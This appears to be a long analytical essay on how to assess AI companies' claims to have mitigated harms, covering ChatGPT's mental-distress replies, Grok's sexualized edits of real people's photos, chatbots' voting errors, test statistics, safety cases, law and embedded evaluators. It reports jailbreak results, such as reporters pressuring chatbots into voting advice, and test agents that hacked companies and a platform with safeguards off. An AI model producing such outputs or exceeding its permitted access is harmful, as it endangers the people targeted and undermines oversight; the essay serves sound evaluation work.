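Suppose a chatbot answers one million prompts a day at 8 watt-hours each, using 8,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A year later, each prompt takes 0.24 watt-hours. If the chatbot now answers 20 million prompts a day, its daily energy use falls to 4,800 kilowatt-hours. If it answers 50 million, it uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours, 50% more than at the start, even though each prompt takes about 33 times less energy.

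The formula works only if "harm per use" is the average, but Google published the median, 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. A small number of very long tasks could use many times more energy and raise the average well above the median. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then underestimate the total.

The two factors also affect each other, as Strubell's point about Jevons's paradox implies. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) credits more efficient hardware and software, together with clean-energy purchases, with avoiding 58 million tons of emissions in 2025. Without these measures, Brandt writes, the company's ambition-based footprint would have been five times as large. That comparison assumes Google would have done the same amount of computing either way. If each prompt still took 33 times as much energy, Google would hardly have offered AI answers so freely, so it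 probably avoided fewer emissions than it reported.

Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with the total harm from energy use. They noted that the computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and they asked whether people in the Maldives or Sudan should bear the climate costs of ever larger English models. But their most prominent figure was for a single search, so it measured harm per use. Dean fairly challenged that figure, but to answer the wider warning, he would have needed evidence that efficiency was improving faster than use was growing. Masanet's study provided some evidence of this for data centers up to 2018. Since then, at least at Google, electricity use has grown much faster than efficiency gains could offset.

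## How company statements about fixed products have held up

Google published enough about its energy use for outsiders to check some of its claims, but when a company says it has fixed a chatbot, outsiders often have only the statement. Users can't easily tell whether the fix has reached them. Outsiders did test the statements companies made between October 2025 and November 2026 about ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress, Grok's editing of photographs of real people, and chatbots' answers about voting.

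### ChatGPT and mental distress

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would relax many of its restrictions and eventually allow erotica for verified adults. His reason was that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). OpenAI was then facing scrutiny over cases of "AI psychosis", a popular term for people losing touch with reality while using a chatbot (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). Altman used the mitigation claim to justify removing other protections, so if the claim was wrong, users would have been worse off than if he had said nothing.

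OpenAI published its evidence 13 days later. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses. The company also estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

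The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the results on OpenAI's test prompts. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Subject of the prompts | Replies that followed OpenAI's rules, before | After | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

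Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the prompts, the judges and the comparison model, though even the experts' figures are substantial.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, recalled in an essay that the company had kept erotica out of its products because some users formed intense attachments to chatbots and it had no safe way to manage this. He doubted that the danger had passed and called on OpenAI to prove that it had. DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted a condensed version of the essay.

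OpenAI's figures were only a partial answer to him. They showed that the model gave better replies, but not that fewer users came to harm. An estimate for one period also can't show whether crises had become rarer. OpenAI had measured ChatGPT before relaxing the restrictions, so the results were weak evidence about how it would behave afterward.

An outside test supported the narrower claim. A laboratory at MIT found the new model "significantly improved" in conversations that imitated mental health crises, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times story. The model still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. The laboratory had worked with OpenAI before, so it was less independent than a complete outsider, but their joint study had produced troubling findings about heavy users. That study also led to a proposal that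 ChatGPT suggest breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI adopted the proposal only months later, and three employees said some colleagues had thought the study too small and poorly designed.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated model was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. It was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT notice warning signs spread across many messages, and called recognizing such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge". The summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, they made little difference to everyday chats.

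Anyone who tests ChatGPT also has to know which model is answering. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that can switch to another model for a single sensitive message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. A researcher could miss this safeguard by testing only the default model, or could test the app and credit the default model with another model's answers.

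Altman was right that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, in the sense of making bad replies rarer. A reviewer could fairly have asked that a paper about how ChatGPT handles a crisis cite the October results. But a paper about erotica and emotional dependence could have kept its warning, because nobody had published a test of that combination.

### Grok and images of real people

In summer 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image generator to its chatbot, Grok, with a mode for adult content. By January 2026, people were using it to alter photographs of women to make them appear undressed. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that Musk's social network, X, responded on January 14 by announcing "technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from letting users alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction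 applied to everyone on X, including paying subscribers.

News coverage sometimes left out the words "the Grok account", which mattered because Grok also had its own app and website. The headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) describes a much wider fix than X announced, although the article quotes the announcement accurately. A reviewer who had seen only the headline could have told an author, in good faith, that the problem was fixed.

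Grok's app and website could apparently still produce such images when testers tried them soon after the announcement, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*. A week after the announcement, Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had also found that people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals.

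The most detailed retest is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026). Nine reporters gave the chatbot requests and sometimes told it that the person in the photograph did not consent. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a computer security company, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

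The second rate is lower, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be due to chance. Neither rate shows how often ordinary users got such images, because the reporters wrote their prompts to test the safeguard. But the reporters had often given Grok the information that should have made it refuse, and its failures didn't depend on hidden meanings or elaborate tricks.

X's claim held up where it applied. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Grok account was no longer producing the earlier flood of such images. This probably helped people who saw the images in their feeds, but people were still at risk if a stranger uploaded their photograph to the app.

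xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies." It therefore gave no reason to think that the reporters had used an old version or misread the results. Products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so an effective safeguard was evidently possible. A risk paper that called the harm unavoidable would have been wrong, but one that warned about Grok in particular would have been right even after the announcement.

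### Chatbots and voting rules

Anthropic published more evidence for its election safeguards than X did for its restrictions, but little of it concerned the accuracy of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described a banner on Claude.ai, the consumer version of its chatbot. When Americans asked about registration, polling places or election dates, the banner would direct them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information.

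The company also tested two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Opus responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Sonnet 99.8 percent. On another set of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information," but a model that searches the web can still pick the wrong deadline from the results.

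The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of AI systems' answers to election questions. Researchers at Dewey Digital took questions from popular Google searches and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

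About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. The overall rate therefore understates the problem for Claude's users and overstates it for users of most other systems. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

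McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR on November 2, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface developers use to build Claude into other software. The researchers answered that they had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

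Neither reply, as reported, gave an error rate for the web version. The testers' comparison weakens Anthropic's explanation, but both sides could be partly right. The banner on Claude.ai appears alongside the answer without correcting it, so a user could read the same wrong deadline as a developer but also see a link to the right one. Comparing only the answers' text would miss that benefit, although a voter who trusted the answer might never follow the link.

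Some of the October answers may also predate improvements to Claude and ChatGPT. On October 14, Anthropic announced further safeguards in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), including answers tailored to the user's state, based on information that the nonprofit Democracy Works collects from election offices. Anthropic expected to add this feature to Claude.ai later that month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* included an October 20 update on official voting data in ChatGPT. Any answers that predate these changes would still show what voters were reading a few weeks before the election, when registration deadlines were passing in many states.

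Microsoft said that it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". It gave no date or new error rate, so readers could not tell whether the improvements came before or after the test, or whether they were large enough to matter. An author who cited the one-in-four figure would have reason to mention Microsoft's statement but not to change the figure.

NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in several New York races. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry", Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI soon produced lists of candidates for an invented liberal voter and an invented conservative one. Gemini still declined. Anthropic replied that Claude had framed its lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations in a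 sample from late September. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters used ChatGPT.

Both replies concern how often the situation arises, while NPR had tested whether the refusals would last. Frequency affects the total harm, as it did with energy use, but it can change quickly. In Anthropic's September sample, 0.51 percent of conversations were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share was above 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The company also found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in obscure contests, such as judicial races, where they had fewer other sources to check.

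### A retest that supported the companies

Two years before Anthropic, Meta and Google had given much the same explanation, and a retest supported them. The news organization Proof News had asked election officials and other experts to rate more than 130 answers from five AI models to questions about voting, and many were wrong. Meta and Google replied that the testers had used the developer interface and that the consumer versions would better reflect the companies' work on accuracy.

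Proof News responded to the objection by testing the consumer versions. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, from about March 2024, its reporters asked the free versions of four chatbots six questions each. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a federal website that leads to official voting information. Gemini consistently told users to try a Google search, in line with Google's promise the previous December to restrict its election answers. These replies weren't very informative, but they contained none of the errors that had appeared through the developer interface.

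The test had only six questions, and Proof News had already sent them to the companies, which could have prepared for them. But Meta and Google made the simple claim that their consumer chatbots sent voters to other sources, and six questions are enough to catch a chatbot that regularly fails to do so. Citing only the first test as evidence about those chatbots would have misled readers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to direct voters to particular websites, but in the same retest neither chatbot did so in reply to any of the questions, including "Where do I vote?", which OpenAI had used as an example. Anthropic said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed its safeguard. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions more accurately than the developer versions had, though. Both correctly answered, for example, that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate near polling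 places.

A chatbot that sends voters elsewhere instead of answering can't give them a false deadline, but it also doesn't help those who need the correct one. In the 2026 test, 32 percent of the Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

### Why claims and tests disagree

The difference between interfaces supported Meta's and Google's defense, because the public had better protection than the testers had seen. A similar difference counted against Grok's company, because the Grok app had less protection than the Grok account on X.

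| Source of disagreement | Example | What it did to the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Different version | Amazon's reply that auditors had used an "outdated version" of its face software | Supported it, but only for the new version |
| Different interface | Meta AI and Gemini in 2024 | Supported it |
| Different interface | Grok's app and website in 2026 | Limited it to the account on X |
| Partial rollout | Claude's promised link to TurboVote in 2024 | Made it premature |
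| Different measure | Anthropic's test of how often Claude searched the web | Left the accuracy of the answers unknown |
| Safeguard off for some users | Claude on the developer interface in 2026 | Possibly limited it to Claude.ai, though the testers disagreed |

Even outside tests can produce very different results when they use different measures. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent of the answers failed. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions. The two tests used different chatbots and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But an author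 who cited only one of them could make election answers look fairly reliable or almost useless.

Outsiders find it hardest to notice safeguards that are off for only some users, because the public version may work exactly as the company says. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. Chan thought the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect where the companies have used the models.

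Two incidents in 2026 support the concern. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during testing without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. A reviewer of a paper on such attacks could correctly point out that Claude's public version has those protections, but the models that attacked the three companies did not have them.

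## What evidence a claim of mitigation should carry

The disputes over Amazon's face software, Grok and ChatGPT would have been easier to settle if the companies had said at the start exactly what they had tested. Authors and reviewers can ask for seven details before they rely on a mitigation claim.

| Detail | Mistake it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harm, and how the testers measured it | Taking a narrow improvement for a broad one | Bolukbasi's method removed the gender direction from word embeddings but left most of the stereotyped groupings |
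| The system's version and the date of the test | Applying a result to a system that has since changed | Auditors tested Amazon's face software three months before a major update |
| Where the measure is in force | Assuming that it protects everyone | X restricted the Grok account while people could still misuse Grok's app |
| Results before and after | Crediting the measure with safety the system already had | A filter lets 3 percent of attacks through, but so did the model without it (invented) |
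| The kind of test | Treating a static test as proof against a determined attacker | The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 percent |
| Who ran the test | Missing a conflict of interest or an unusual way of counting | IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent where outside auditors found 17 |
| What remains | Reading "reduced" as "gone" | The patched DNA-screening software still missed some dangerous designs |

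A claim of mitigation should identify the version of both the model and the software around it. An AI agent pairs a model with software, called a harness, that lets it carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company that has tested only the model may therefore know little about the agent it sells.

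The "before" and "after" figures should come from the same attacks on the same model, with only the mitigation changed. If the company replaces the model at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused the difference. The company should also report how often the system refuses harmless requests, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every request.

A description of the test should include the attackers' skill and resources. Cybersecurity specialists already separate these from the strength of the defense using a method called FAIR, which *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recommends for AI. The article also recommends using both internal and external auditors, as large businesses do, so that two independent groups look for faults. Internal auditors usually know the system better, while external auditors have less reason to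 overlook a failure.

Evidence of mitigation should cover how severe the remaining cases are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A filter that stops 99 percent of attacks could still miss the most dangerous ones. Ziosi and colleagues also do not count a step as mitigation if it only transfers the risk to someone else. By that standard, a company that buys insurance against lawsuits over its chatbot has not mitigated the risk to the chatbot's users.

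### What zero failures can prove

Suppose testers run n independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 720 runs, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.42 percent. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. PromptArmor's 0.00 percent, from 629 scenarios, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent, and that bound applies only to the static attacks in that test.

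The runs are often less independent than the formula requires. Suppose the 720 runs are ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. The bound of 0.42 percent still holds for the average success rate on those 72 scenarios. But readers usually want to know about new scenarios, and the repeats add little information about those, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack nine more times. The cautious approach is to count each scenario once, which gives a bound of 3/72, or 4.2 percent.

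The truth may lie between the two. Statisticians adjust for repeats with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 720 runs are worth about 257 independent ones, and the bound is 1.2 percent. When every run has the same result, however, testers have no way to estimate ρ from the data. They should report the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs, so that readers can work out the cautious figure for themselves.

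Neither bound covers kinds of attack the testers did not sample, and an adaptive attacker looks for these. If all 72 scenarios are in English, the result gives no upper limit for attacks in Spanish, however many times the testers repeat the scenarios.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A low success rate per attempt can still mean that most persistent attackers succeed. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is:

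1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Even for the good result above, if the true rate were at the upper bound of 0.42 percent, the chance would be about a third.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and its prediction can be too low or too high if they aren't. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than predicted, while one who keeps sending the same prompt to a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing. Successes may also be concentrated in a few requests. Suppose 1 percent of forbidden requests always work and the rest never do. The success rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts at a single request succeed only 1 percent of the time. A company can also suspend the account after the tenth attempt, though the attacker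 may open another. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they allowed per request and how many requests eventually succeeded.

### A worked claim

Suppose a company announces that "a filter cut successful attacks from 40 percent to 1 percent." The claim includes two results but no definition of an attack or a success, and none of the other details in the table.

A researcher writing a risk paper asks the company about its filter and gets a full answer. The company tested whether the filter stops the chatbot from helping with fraud. In March 2026, its staff combined each of 25 known jailbreaks with 20 requests and ran the resulting 500 prompts once each on version 3 of the chatbot. The filter reduced the number of successful prompts from 200 to five, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 2 percent. The filter protects the company's website and app but not the developer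 interface, through which other businesses use the model.

This is good evidence of a large improvement. If the 500 prompts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new rate would be about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, far below 40 percent. But the prompts came from only 25 jailbreaks, each applied to 20 requests. If one jailbreak produced all five successes, it worked on 25 percent of its requests, and an attacker who knew about it would use only that one. One successful jailbreak out of 25 would also be compatible with about a fifth of similar jailbreaks getting past the filter.

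The author could fairly write: "In March 2026, the company tested a filter on version 3 with 500 prompts based on known jailbreaks. For fraud requests, the filter cut the success rate from 40 to 1 percent. It does not cover the developer interface, and we know of no adaptive or independent test."

If the company had refused to answer, a shorter sentence would have been fair: "The company reports that a filter cut successful attacks from 40 percent to 1 percent but has not described the test."

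How much the rest of the paper must change depends on its subject. An author who found that known jailbreaks on the company's website often produced help with fraud would have to revise that finding or say that it applies to the earlier version. An author who studied shopping assistants built through the developer interface could leave the conclusion unchanged.

### Reporting results before and after mitigation

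*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies test each advanced model twice. The first test uses a version that refuses nothing, to estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The second uses the version on sale, to measure how well the safeguards work. Because people keep inventing jailbreaks, the second result is only a lower limit on the possible harm.

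Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI illustrated the idea with four models that were current in early 2025. They could not get the unrestricted versions, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models would answer. They then rewrote some of these as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with 10 to 15 percent, but it scored only 45 percent on the multiple-choice questions.

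A reader would have thought o1 as risky as GPT-4o from the knowledge scores alone, and as risky as Gemini from the compliance rates alone, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would have given an attacker much better help with chemistry. The example is stronger as an illustration than as a measurement, because there were only 39 dangerous requests, and a model that complied with four of them could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent.

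In a review of company publications that is now nearly two years old, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had given detailed results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google had reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models for dangerous knowledge, but had not said how often that version refused, and had published no results with the safeguards on.

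The distinction helps authors and reviewers choose the figure that fits the paper. A paper about what criminals could do with a stolen or freely downloadable model needs the result without safeguards, while a paper about a protected chatbot needs the result with them. Bowen and colleagues accept that their proposal mainly concerns misuse by people and would reveal less about a model that deceives its testers. They also accept that making an unrestricted version creates a security risk, since someone could steal it.

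### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, defense and other dangerous industries often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In a safety case, an AI company could argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, or that it has the knowledge but reliably refuses to share it. A safety case includes much of what a good mitigation claim needs, because its writers have to name the use and connect each piece of evidence to the conclusion.

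Bowen and colleagues argue that a company that has shown its model lacks knowledge of weapons should still test whether the model refuses requests about them, because the company may rely on the same safeguards in its next, more capable model. Others think one convincing argument is enough. The possibility of reuse is a good reason to run both tests, but a risk paper about the current model would be wrong to ignore a sound safety case just because it rests on only one of them.

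In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to how AI companies have used the idea. They reviewed five companies' safety policies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. No policy stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how to estimate risk before and after mitigation. Some companies also treated a model's test results as the limit of its abilities, although users may later find ways to get more out of it.

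The best example Collman and colleagues give comes from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company promised a "compelling case" that none of the dangers it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Elsewhere in the policy, it said it had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that failing to understand a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

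Collman and his co-authors want companies to publish a probability for each source of risk, even if the number is partly a guess, as NASA does for catastrophic failures. Any such number for an unprecedented disaster would be very uncertain, and a company could choose a reassuring one, but publishing it would at least let critics identify the step they disagreed with. Measuring risk is easier in most risk papers, because researchers can count leaked records or false matches directly. Collman and his co-authors believe superintelligent AI would probably lead to disaster, so they are unlikely to find many safety cases convincing, but readers can check their examples against the policies.

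Outside review can find weaknesses in an argument even when the reviewers accept its general approach. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI's role in speeding up research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

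### Legal standards for company claims

Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, American advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser who says that tests prove the claim must have those tests. In other cases, the amount of evidence required depends partly on what would happen if the claim were false, much as Rudner argued about poisoned drugs and faulty belt buckles. The FTC does not require companies to publish their evidence, so outsiders may have nothing to check even when a company complies.

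The FTC applied this rule to a bias claim in December 2024. IntelliVision had advertised that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The agency alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this and that the software's error rates in NIST's tests varied between groups. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it had advertised. In a settlement, IntelliVision agreed not to make claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

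People disagree about what makes software biased, and Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, did not want the agency to choose one meaning for everyone. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so he thought it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. This standard gives companies a strong reason to define the harm narrowly and openly. A company that advertised equal error rates for men and women on passport photographs would need to prove only that claim.

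California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers have a defense if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore covers a false assurance about biological weapons but not one about voting deadlines or biased hiring software.

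The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more evidence. Bowen and colleagues quote its second draft, which would have had companies compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". Under the final code, published in July 2025, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of those models, justifying their view that the remaining risk is acceptable. They publish at most a summary, and can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. An author outside the company will therefore see much less than the regulator.

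These standards apply to companies and place no duty on people who write or review risk papers. They may not cover a mitigation claim that a company makes in private. The FTC's policy concerns advertising, so it probably would not have applied to the confidential document that Gebru's manager read to her. A journal or conference that wants evidence for such claims will have to ask for it under its own rules.

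### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, two companies announced closer arrangements with some of their existing outside testers. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. METR may publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require redactions of information in certain predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

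This was a change from the terms METR had accepted earlier in the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing.

OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods since GPT-4. In mid-November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers should therefore check what each assessor agreed to examine before treating a subject's absence from its report as reassuring.

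METR's first large assessment at Anthropic showed how much these limits can matter. From August 12 to October 29, its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

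METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities.

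METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The claim in question was about the size of a risk rather than a mitigation, but readers needed the same kind of evidence to judge it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

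METR found that the public wording understated the acceleration. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording left out the company's admission that the speedup might already have exceeded two. METR's later estimate is for October, so it does not prove the August wording wrong.

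The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' October assessment, Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

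Embedded evaluators can therefore correct a company's public account in ways that outsiders who see only the published version could not. But they are not fully independent, since the company controls their access. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. An author who cites such an assessment should mention who controlled the evidence and how much of it the public can see.

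### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies can reasonably object that a full account of a safeguard would help people get around it. Anthropic gives this as one reason for relying on evaluators, along with the need to protect commercial secrets. In the worked example, publishing the five prompts that got past the filter would show fraudsters how to evade it.

Most of the seven details carry little danger of this kind. An attacker learns almost nothing from the date of a test, the number of prompts or the name of the organization that ran it. Even keeping a defense's design secret may give limited protection. Attacks on MELON usually succeeded without knowledge of its design, although knowing it helped.

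The hardest details to publish are where a safeguard is missing and which attacks still work, because users need them as much as attackers do. A business that builds a shopping assistant through an unprotected developer interface won't know to add its own filter unless someone tells it that the company's filter is missing. The company could warn its business customers first and publish the gap after a fixed delay, as Project Zero does with security flaws. It could also publish the number and severity of the attacks that still work but withhold the prompts.

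When even the figures would be dangerous to publish, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish whether a model has crossed a set threshold and give the exact results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. A company can also let an outsider read the unredacted text and judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. SB 53 allows companies to redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

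Anthropic gave a different reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if METR could not otherwise have published. Anthropic's argument is plausible for details of how it trains its models, but much weaker for the success rate of a jailbreak filter, which is of very little use to a competitor trying to build a better model.
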